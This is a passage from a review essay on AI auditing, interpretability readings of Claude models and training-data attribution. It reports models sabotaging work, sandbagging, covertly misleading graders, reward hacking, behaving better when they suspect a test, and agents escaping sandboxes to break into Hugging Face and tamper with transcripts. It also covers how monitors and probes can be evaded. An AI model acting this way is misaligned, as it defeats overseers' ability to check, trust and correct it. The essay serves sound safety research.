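A later tool takes a different approach. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained hundreds of versions of Llama to have known behaviours. They then trained a small add-on to the weights that makes such a model describe its own behaviour when asked. An agent with this tool succeeded on AuditBench 59% of the time, against 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool in their comparison. (The revised AuditBench paper puts an older tool at 58.0%, so the lead may be small.)

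When Shenoy and colleagues applied the add-on to the open version of the auditing-game model, the model described 16 of the 52 mistakes it exploited, while the unmodified model admitted only two. The modified model never mentioned its aim of pleasing reward models. An auditor might therefore have fixed those 16 behaviours and left the aim in place.

The AuditBench scores are not quite the detection rates a real audit needs. Every target had a planted behaviour, and the agent was told to find it. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and can't make ten guesses and count the audit a success if one is right. The scores also don't show how often the agent would have reported a hidden behaviour in a model that had none.

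### Why good evidence can fail to help an investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also examined what each tool revealed before any agent used it. Some tools produced informative evidence but did not raise the agent's success rate, which the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent never tried unsupported text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could write the first words of the target's answer, it often chose words the target would probably have produced anyway.

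Tools could also distract the agent. Steering intended to make targets more honest led them to claim faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Its overall success rate with this tool was 22.3%, well below its rate with no tool.

In other cases the agent saw the right evidence but failed to work out what it meant. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a useful clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Such a clue is much easier to recognise for someone who already knows the answer, so a researcher's demonstration of a tool can make it look more useful than it is.

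More capable agents may narrow the gap, and a human expert might have noticed the programming clue. For now, the gap is a reason to test the whole audit, including whoever carries it out, because a developer's report of using a good tool does not show that the audit was good.

### An overt saboteur

Whereas AuditBench tests research tools, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tests a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for instance by deleting files or breaking code, and included two models without such training. None of the saboteurs was trained to hide what it did.

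An automated agent first produced about 2,100 test conversations with the five models. A researcher who normally does this job at Anthropic then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models.

The human researcher was essential because the agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

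Unlike AuditBench, this experiment included benign models, so it also tested for false alarms. But it was very small. A procedure that catches only 37% of such saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time. The audit was also mainly behavioural, so its success supports careful testing more than interpretability. Treutlein and colleagues say that subtle sabotage disguised as honest mistakes would be much harder to detect.

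*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied a fault closer to this harder kind, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. In the game, one team trained models to sandbag and another tried to identify them. According to Shenoy and colleagues, none of the ten detection methods identified the sandbagging models reliably. Some methods, including sparse autoencoders and probes, looked promising after the game, but by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues do not count this as strong evidence that the methods would have worked during the game. They also could not estimate a detection rate, because the study had ten models and only one team of investigators.

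Later, the add-on that makes models describe themselves gave a weak signal on two of these models. Claims of some form of sandbagging appeared in 33.0% of their answers, but also in 15.8% of answers from comparable models that did not sandbag. That result would justify examining a model more closely, but would not establish whether it was sandbagging.

### From planted faults to natural ones

Planted faults might be easier to find than natural ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models that researchers had trained further on a narrow subject. They ran random web text through each model before and after this training, and subtracted the earlier activations from the later ones. The difference carried traces of the training subject even though the text was unrelated to it. When they amplified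 this difference in a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with baking instructions.

An AI agent that saw these differences identified at least the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models, even with ten times as many questions. The broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace of this kind. The method therefore works partly because narrow training is repetitive. When the team mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data, the agents mostly failed, although in some cases the models also learned the planted facts less well.

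This affects how to read AuditBench, where white-box tools did best on models trained on a large set of documents about a single behaviour. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports the same pattern for a newer white-box method that compares a model's weights before and after training. The method improved greatly on earlier ones for models trained on documents, but did hardly better than the baseline for those trained on conversations. Half of those conversations were ordinary chat, which may have removed some of the traces. The successes on models trained on documents could therefore overstate how well white-box tools would find a fault that arose gradually from varied training.

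It is also unclear here whether a model's deception is a strategy or a reflex. Smith and colleagues point out that this sort of training mainly shapes what a model does, and only indirectly what it believes.

In other ways, planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench models were trained intensively not to confess their faults, while most released models were not trained to hide theirs. Ordinary users may run into a natural fault within days. The automated agents that Anthropic built in 2025 also found unplanned behaviours in its Claude 4 models.

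The best comparison would test the same method on both planted and unplanted faults. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They train a model on examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small, random share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the tendency should learn the behaviour more easily than one that doesn't. The method distinguished models with planted faults from sound ones, and it also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, a released Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any. Training with 5% of the trainable weights free to change produced 64% of the effect of unrestricted training for this behaviour, but 0% for two behaviours the model was not known to have, lashing out at users and recommending hard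 drugs.

This is encouraging, but Kane and colleagues do not report rates of missed faults or false alarms, and an auditor has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it. Other researchers had also discovered the study's natural behaviours beforehand. Any test on natural faults has this limitation, because researchers can score a method only on faults that someone has found, and the faults everyone missed may be different.

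A model that can reason about the audit may mislead the auditors, and the detection rates measured so far are weak evidence of how often auditors would find faults in such a model.

### What a clean audit supports

Detection rates from planted faults are still useful if a clean audit is taken as evidence about faults similar to the planted ones. If a model has a 5% chance of a fault before the audit, and the audit wrongly flags 10% of sound models, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2.4% at a detection rate of 58%, the best score in the revised AuditBench results. At 22%, the average on AuditBench's hardest targets, a clean result lowers it only to about 4.4%. Both calculations favor the audit, because they treat AuditBench's ten guesses as one clear alarm.

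The saboteur test supports the narrower but firmer conclusion that Anthropic's audit would probably reveal open sabotage of the company's work by a current Claude model, as long as a person read the worst transcripts. If a model passes the audit, Anthropic has some reason to rely on it for internal work that people continue to check. Passing doesn't justify ending those checks, since subtle sabotage could go undetected in the same audit.

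An audit that finds no fault is more informative if the auditors also report which planted faults the same procedure has caught, how well those models concealed them, and how often it flagged a sound model as faulty. The auditors should also report what access they had. In the auditing game, the only team that failed was the one without the training data, which an outside auditor would also lack if the developer only let them chat with the model.

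## Readings of the internals of released models

When a developer examines a model that it plans to release, nobody knows in advance what faults the model has. Investigators who think they have found one must confirm it some other way, and those who find none can't tell whether they missed something. Much of the published work of this kind comes from Anthropic's system cards, the long documents in which the company describes how it tested the models it releases.

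Internal evidence plays a growing part in these cards. In 2025, researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests to see whether it would behave worse. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) describes similar experiments and adds activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular output. The researchers used these tools to study specific oddities, such as unexpected switches of language. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, they found signs that the model was reasoning, without writing it down, about how its work would be graded. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. By then, an investigator with interpretability tools was reviewing every transcript in one of the company's main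 audits.

### Suppressing a model's recognition of a test

Anthropic put Sonnet 4.5 through 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. It never misbehaved, but in more than 80 of them it said it suspected a test. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post by a writer who builds probes, summarises what the researchers did next. They looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent this suspicion. They found some of these using simple contrasts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" against the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". They then steered the model away from these directions and ran the scenarios again.

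When steered, the model mentioned tests less often. It misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of scenarios with some of the directions, though most settings gave a rate between 0 and 5%. Steering along random directions had neither effect, so general damage to the network is an unlikely explanation. The model's predecessor misbehaved about 11% of the time without any steering.

The size of the rise is uncertain. Zero failures in 100 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, so the lower steered results may not show any change. The highest result is also the most likely to be partly due to chance. Nobody knows how much of the model's suspicion the steering removed, or how closely a steered model resembles an unsteered one that hasn't noticed it is being tested.

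Researchers also disagree about what the rise means. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Sonnet 4.5 recognised the tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action in order to pass. According to Henry, Anthropic's researchers think that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Under both accounts, misbehaviour should rise when recognition falls, so the experiment doesn't show which is right. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants to rely on the model, because under either account the perfect score may not carry over to cases that don't look like tests. It matters a good deal to anyone who thinks trust requires goodwill, because a person who needs reminding of her principles differs in goodwill from one who behaves well only when watched.

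The newest card uses a different measure. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a judge scores each audit transcript from 1 to 10 based on the evidence the investigator found inside the model. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

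As cheema points out, these figures don't show how the model's behaviour changed. Recognising a test might have made the model more careful in most of the 43%, or it might have affected only details. The score is also a judgement about cause and effect based on reading a transcript, whereas the researchers who studied Sonnet 4.5 changed the supposed cause and counted the results. The older experiment, though uncertain, is therefore more useful for deciding how far to discount a good audit result.

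Recognising tests would be harmless in a model that behaved the same way whether or not it was being tested. Anthropic asks for this in its constitution for Claude, and cheema calls the property evaluation invariance. Suppression experiments are a direct way to test for it.

### Natural language autoencoders

Steering requires researchers to guess in advance which concept matters. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that works without such a guess. It turns an activation into a few short passages of English, which investigators can read for clues.

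The tool has two modules, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor, which uses only the earlier layers of its copy, receives the description and tries to recover the activation. It never sees the original, so everything it knows about the activation has to come from the text. If $h$ is the original activation and $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction, training aims to reduce the average squared distance between them:

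$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2\right]$$

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2\right]}$$

A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Training has two stages. The verbalizer initially produces nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and describe what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Training both modules on these descriptions usually raised the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. In the second stage, the verbalizer writes its own descriptions and receives a higher reward when the reconstructor recovers the activation more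 accurately, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions leave out a substantial part of the variation in the activations.

This procedure does not reward descriptions for being true or readable. The two modules could in principle develop a private code, and in some early runs without the first stage, the text became garbled as scores rose. To check for a code, the researchers paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. The verbalizer also first learned its task from another model's guesses about what a model might be thinking, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

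### Three investigations

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the tool's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then looked at five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply early on and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

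The model seemed to give too much weight to the user's supposed native language, which suggested that some training examples might pair a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language. The team searched the training data and found such examples. This is the most convincing of the published cases, because the descriptions led to a prediction about the training data that the researchers could check without the tool. If retraining the model without those examples removed the problem, that would be stronger evidence that they caused it.

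Another investigation examined a case in which Opus 4.6 appeared dishonest. The model had to solve a sum with a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. It reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. They referred to deception only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone. Attribution graphs confirmed that the model had calculated 491 in advance. The evidence that it had no plan to deceive is weaker, because it depends on the absence of references to deception in the earlier descriptions.

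The Mythos Preview case is more worrying and harder to confirm. In one training episode, the model used a macro (a shortcut that carries out a series of steps) despite instructions not to, then added a line to its code saying it hadn't used one. According to the descriptions, the model was thinking about whoever would grade the work and regarded the line as a way to mislead them, but none of this appeared in its written reasoning or its answer.

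To test whether such descriptions can reflect real causes, the team studied a simpler case in Opus 4.6. A user asked for an odd number, but the model's background instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the tool's description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random direction. This supports the tool's account of the number task, but the model's behaviour there was fragile, and the team apparently couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. The experiment makes the reading of Mythos Preview more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

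### Signs of a test that the model doesn't mention

Models usually reveal evaluation awareness by writing that they suspect a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for awareness that Opus 4.6 did not put into words. They sampled 50 random points in each response and had another model grade the descriptions from those points. If any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test, they counted the transcript as aware. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. Two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work (4%) also counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

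The standard is easy to meet by accident. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, it would flag about 5% of all transcripts. The low rate for ordinary coding suggests that the grader made fewer mistakes than that, at least on coding transcripts.

The researchers can't observe what the model believes, so they tried to change it and checked whether the readings changed too. The tool reported awareness more often when they steered the model towards its representation of being tested, and less often when they steered it away. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, they turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone trying to identify a compound made in the lab. Reported awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences could be due to chance.

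These results show that the tool responds to something related to testing, but they are weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested. Steering adds the idea of a test to the activations, so a tool that reads activations should be expected to detect it. The rewritten prompts also look less like exam questions, and a person can recognise an exam question in a textbook without thinking she is sitting the exam. The graders tried to exclude descriptions that only mentioned a task's format, but the boundary is hard to draw. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the readings are useful for comparing situations but do not measure how strongly the model believes anything.

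The tool can also miss awareness that the model states in writing. In a scenario testing whether the model will resort to blackmail, the tool detected less awareness than the model had expressed in its responses. Those responses ran to thousands of words, and the 50 sampled points mostly missed the place where the model voiced its suspicion. Even descriptions taken right next to that place did not mention the suspicion.

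### False claims and ways to catch them

The descriptions often contain false claims. When the model was reading about Korean historical records, for example, the tool wrongly reported that the text mentioned a particular chronicle by name. Investigators can easily catch such errors by checking the text, but they can't check claims about what the model was thinking this way.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore studied the checkable claims to learn which kinds to believe. They had another model extract each claim from a sample of descriptions and compare it with the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and even false claims were usually related to the subject. True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false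 one, but the effect varied too much to show whether a particular claim was true.

Investigators read the descriptions for recurring themes, then use other methods to test those themes. This is sensible, but it assumes that the tool makes roughly the same kinds of errors about the model's thoughts as it does about the text. That may be false, because the verbalizer is also a language model and could draw an inference that the original model never made. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical forum post, argues that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced an explanation, and that the tool may invent the thoughts that investigators want to monitor. So although the tool starts from activations, its output is a post-hoc explanation until someone confirms it with an experiment on the model.

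The model from Anthropic's auditing game has a known hidden aim, pleasing reward models, so it can be used to test auditing methods. In the original game, the only team without the training data failed to find this aim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later showed that an auditing agent could identify it without that data by using a natural language autoencoder trained on general text. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text did not help. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions from the natural language autoencoder that referred to this as a known bias of reward models.

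The success depended partly on prior knowledge. The researchers read a layer where earlier work had already located the relevant concept, and a tool trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. They also widened the marking scheme to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the old scheme had undervalued it. The tool did not help the agent find many more of the individual behaviours. (The add-on that Shenoy and colleagues trained had the opposite pattern on an open version of this model, admitting to many of the behaviours but never to the aim.)

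### Whether bad news is better evidence than good news

These readings seem to justify distrust more easily than confidence. Awareness readings show one reason. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the tool, it found awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. Suppose someone mixes equal numbers of those transcripts with ordinary coding transcripts, 4% of which the tool flags, and picks one at random. Before any reading, the chance that it comes from the benchmark is 50%. If the tool flags it, the chance rises to about 87%:

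$$\frac{0.26}{0.26 + 0.04} \approx 0.87$$

If the tool doesn't flag a transcript, the chance that it comes from the benchmark falls only to about 44%, because 74% of the benchmark transcripts and 96% of the others also get no flag. The tool flagged only two of the others, the remaining 4%, so the exact numbers are rough. But a flag and its absence differ in strength as evidence because the tool's detection rate is low, not because one of them is bad news. If the tool flagged 95% of the benchmark transcripts, a transcript without a flag would have only a 5% chance of coming from the benchmark.

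Some of the readings from Opus 4.6 are reassuring. When the model ignored the rigged tool, evidence that it had already worked out the answer made a more innocent explanation likely. The team also examined nine alignment evaluations from the model's audit and found almost no awareness of being tested, stated or unstated, on six of them. This is some evidence that the model wasn't behaving well on those six only because it was being tested, although the blackmail scenario shows that the tool can miss such awareness. Worrying readings can also mislead, since someone who saw only the reference to deception in the rigged-tool case might have reported that the model was lying.

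A narrow reassuring claim can therefore be as well supported as a narrow worrying one. General reassuring claims are still harder to support because, as Shen points out, one confirmed episode shows that a model sometimes misleads its graders, but many clean readings don't show that it never does. The readings also cover only a small part of what a model does. The tool writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for every activation it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every point in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

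Internal evidence may deserve more weight in released models than in models with planted faults. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, an essay by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, observes that companies work hard to make their chatbots sound friendly. A chatbot's text may therefore reveal less about it than its activations do. This would hold only as long as nobody trains the model to produce harmless-looking activations. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that rewarding models for harmless-looking readings would teach them to satisfy whatever reads their activations. Henry cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues that reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training.

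These readings support useful but limited claims. Sonnet 4.5 probably earned its perfect score partly because it recognised the tests. Early versions of Opus 4.6 represented the user as a speaker of another language before switching to that language. Mythos Preview may have tried to mislead a grader at least once, which is a reason to check its reports about its own work. None of these findings would justify a general claim that a model is safe. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from its models' alignment from "very low" to "low", and its *System Card: Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) gave recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations as the reason. The models' actions on real computer systems affected that estimate more than any reading of their internals did.

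### Two research teams change direction

The teams that do much of this research have lowered their hopes of understanding models completely. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team would instead work directly on safety problems and measure progress with proxy tasks, objective tests that stand in for the real goal.

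They explain the change partly by their experience with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 they tried to rebuild activations more accurately from fewer dictionary entries, but they didn't know how useful a given improvement was. They learned far more from practical comparisons, like the one with ordinary probes for detecting harmful requests. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment is their main example of the new approach. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) noted that simple steering had worked better in that experiment than more complex methods.

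One commenter on the announcement replied that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that nobody could have planned Newton's or Darwin's work by asking what it would be good for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that if researchers judge every tool against behavioural methods that take fewer resources, they will keep only the work that outperforms those methods, whether or not it produced any understanding.

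Someone deciding whether to rely on a model still needs proxy tasks most, because these tasks show how often a tool works and whether a simpler one would do. The critics have a stronger point about the long term, since a team that stops pursuing complete understanding is unlikely ever to be able to show that a model has no dangerous mechanism. Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept that the pursuit of complete understanding might succeed with enough time, but they consider that goal far out of reach.

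Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts, but now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include detecting misbehaviour that models don't put into words, finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, and basic research on how models think and generalise.

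Lindsey's most pressing reason concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning many models write out before they answer. Monitors can read it for signs of bad intentions, which takes few resources and often works. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems than earlier Claude models without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As more of the thinking happens only in the activations, a monitor that reads text will miss more of it.

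Training can also make a model's written reasoning less honest. If the system that rewards the model has access to its chain of thought, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the chain of thought to the reward system for several models, including Opus 4.6. So when Opus 4.6 doesn't mention a test in its reasoning, that is weaker evidence that it didn't recognize one.

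These developments make internal evidence more necessary but no more accurate. They may also make it harder to check, because researchers check internal readings partly by comparing them with written reasoning. The best argument for using both internal readings and written reasoning is that they miss different things. Natural language autoencoders found awareness on seven evaluations where Opus 4.6 stated none, while the model's written reasoning in the blackmail scenario revealed awareness that the tool missed. Nanda argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that an imperfect monitor adds value if its errors differ from those of other monitors.

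Continuous monitoring may require tools that use less computation. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. The company's researchers built probes that detect this signal and can run in real time on large numbers of conversations. Such probes can only monitor for things their makers have thought of.

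### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goodfire, they were trying to find out how to cheat on the test without getting caught. Investigators needed to know what the agents had been thinking, but as far as the published reports show, they had no evidence from the models' internals.

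Researchers from Redwood and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. Henry reports that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a message board the agents had used. The words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" don't appear in METR's 91-page report, and Henry found none of them in OpenAI's 51 pages. METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's researchers couldn't either, so nobody could repeat the episode and record the activations.

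The transcripts were not wholly reliable, because the agents believed that a scorer would read them and had researched ways to fake, edit or delete them. METR found small-scale tampering in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed more skilful tampering. Activations recorded at the time would have been evidence independent of the agents' own account.

This doesn't show that internal monitoring would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI says that its existing monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day earlier, but the monitor wasn't running, so the simplest remedy was to switch it on. Nanda, Engels and colleagues had also warned that most interpretability methods struggle with large models acting over long periods in complex environments, a description that fits this case.

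Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. To look for further cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found no others as serious.

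Natural language autoencoders would take too much computation for a search on that scale, although simple probes might manage it. However the search is done, the transcripts alone may not show why the models acted as they did. A model that attacks a real company because it believes the company is simulated has a different fault from one that has realised the company is real and carries on. Lindsey lists this assessment among the investigations the interpretability team has put effort into, and says that such cases often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

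## Evidence from training data

Interpretability can show what a model computes when it misbehaves, but not how it came to compute that. To find out, researchers look at its training data. When Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian, for example, readings of its internals suggested what to look for in the training data, and a search found it.

Suppose a chatbot says that Seattle built the Space Needle for the 1962 World's Fair. To find out where this came from, someone can search the training data for "Space Needle", look for passages that share the answer's wording, or estimate how the answer would have changed if a certain passage had been missing. The first two methods can show that a passage exists and that it resembles the answer. The third is the hardest to get right, but it is the only one that addresses whether the passage caused the answer.

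### Searching and documenting the data

Searching training data works best when investigators already have a lead, as the teams in Anthropic's auditing game did. OpenAI had one when its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff later noticed that a "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per response nearly 80 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

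Staff then compared training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, a reward meant to encourage the nerdy style tended to favour outputs that mentioned the creatures. Mentions of the creatures also grew, at nearly the same relative rate, in samples without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks some of the rewarded answers ended up in later training data. A search of GPT-5.5's data found many goblins and gremlins, and further investigation found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

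The reward comparison is good evidence of how the habit began, because it shows that training favoured the habit. The search is weaker evidence of how it spread, since a document can contain "goblin" without having contributed to the habit. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. Training a model from the start on the filtered data would test the diagnosis, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then.

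Outsiders can rarely run such a search, because developers often keep their data secret. They depend instead on documentation, in which the developer records where the data came from and what was removed. If the documentation shows that collection stopped in a certain year, for example, users have good reason not to rely on the model's memory for later events. But they have to trust that the documentation is accurate unless they can also inspect the data. Some developers allow this. *Dolma* (2024) presents an open collection of three trillion tokens, which its makers also used to train a small language model.

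### Matching an answer's wording

Open data also makes text matching possible. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI. It compares an answer with the model's entire training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, in five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the data.
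2. Keep the long and unusual ones. The tool multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest results, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the whole conversation.

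The search takes about 4.5 seconds because the developers sorted the data alphabetically in advance, so finding a phrase is much like looking up a word in a dictionary.

The Space Needle claim is one of Liu and colleagues' examples. The tool found the model's wording in the training data, and a user could follow a link to the original web page. If the page is reliable, she has good reason to rely on the claim. But her reason comes from the page, as it would if she had used a search engine, and it doesn't extend to the model's next claim. A popular mistake would also match text in the training data. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes of an answer or as citations that support it.

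A match can also suggest that a model memorised an answer. When an OLMo model solved a mathematics competition problem, the tool found one line of the calculation word for word in the training data. The line gave the number of ways to choose four things from ten as 210. That calculation could appear in the solutions to many problems, so the match is weak evidence of memorisation. A match with the whole problem and its solution would be a good reason to disregard the model's success on that problem.

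Finding no match in the training data is weak evidence that an answer is original, because small changes can hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming variables broke code into short, common fragments. After the renaming, OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method at finding the true source of passages longer than 15 tokens.

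### Estimating influence

The direct way to learn what a document did is to retrain the model without it. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) describes two training runs that were identical except for one example. That example moved the network's weights 44.1% as far as a different random seed would have, but on another measure of the difference between networks, it had only 3.0% of the seed's effect. So even with a perfect experiment, researchers have to decide which effect matters. Retraining the model once for each of billions of documents is also impossible.

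Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula:

$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $z$ is a training document, $z'$ is the output to explain, and $L$ is the model's error on either one. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how much the error would change if each weight increased slightly. $H$ describes how sharply the average training error curves as the weights change. The sharper the curve, the more the rest of the data limits how far the weights would move. The formula estimates how far each weight would move if the document counted for less in training, and multiplies that by how much a change in the weight would affect the output. A positive score means the document supported the output.

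For example, a model with a single weight might predict the same length of hospital stay for every patient. Its error is half the squared difference between the predicted and actual stay, so training on ten patients sets the weight to their average, here 5 days. A new patient stays 3 days, so the error for that patient is 2. One of the ten training patients stayed 9 days. The gradient is $5 - 3 = 2$ for the new patient and $5 - 9 = -4$ for this training patient, and $H$ is 1, so the influence is $2 \times 1 \times (-4) = -8$. Dividing by the ten training patients gives −0.8, the estimated change in the new patient's error if this training patient were removed. Retraining on the other nine gives an average of 4.56 days and an error of 1.21, an actual change of −0.79.

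The estimate is less reliable for a language model. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, but developers usually stop earlier, and the error may have no single lowest point. Researchers must also approximate $H$, because its number of entries is the square of the number of weights. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets influence as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of the effect of retraining without that sentence.

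### How well the estimates match retraining

To test the estimates, researchers retrain a model on many random portions of its data and check whether the influence scores predict how the outputs will vary. A perfect method scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, ran this test on 400 retrained versions of GPT-2:

| Method | How it works | Score |
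|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Works backwards through every step of the training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Divides the run into a few segments and approximates each | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Applies an influence function to the finished model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Does the same with compressed gradients, to handle very large datasets | 0.184 |

The method best suited to very large datasets was the least accurate. MAGIC requires a record of the training run, which outsiders rarely have. *MAGIC* (2025) also reports that the method's predictions get worse as researchers remove more of the training data.

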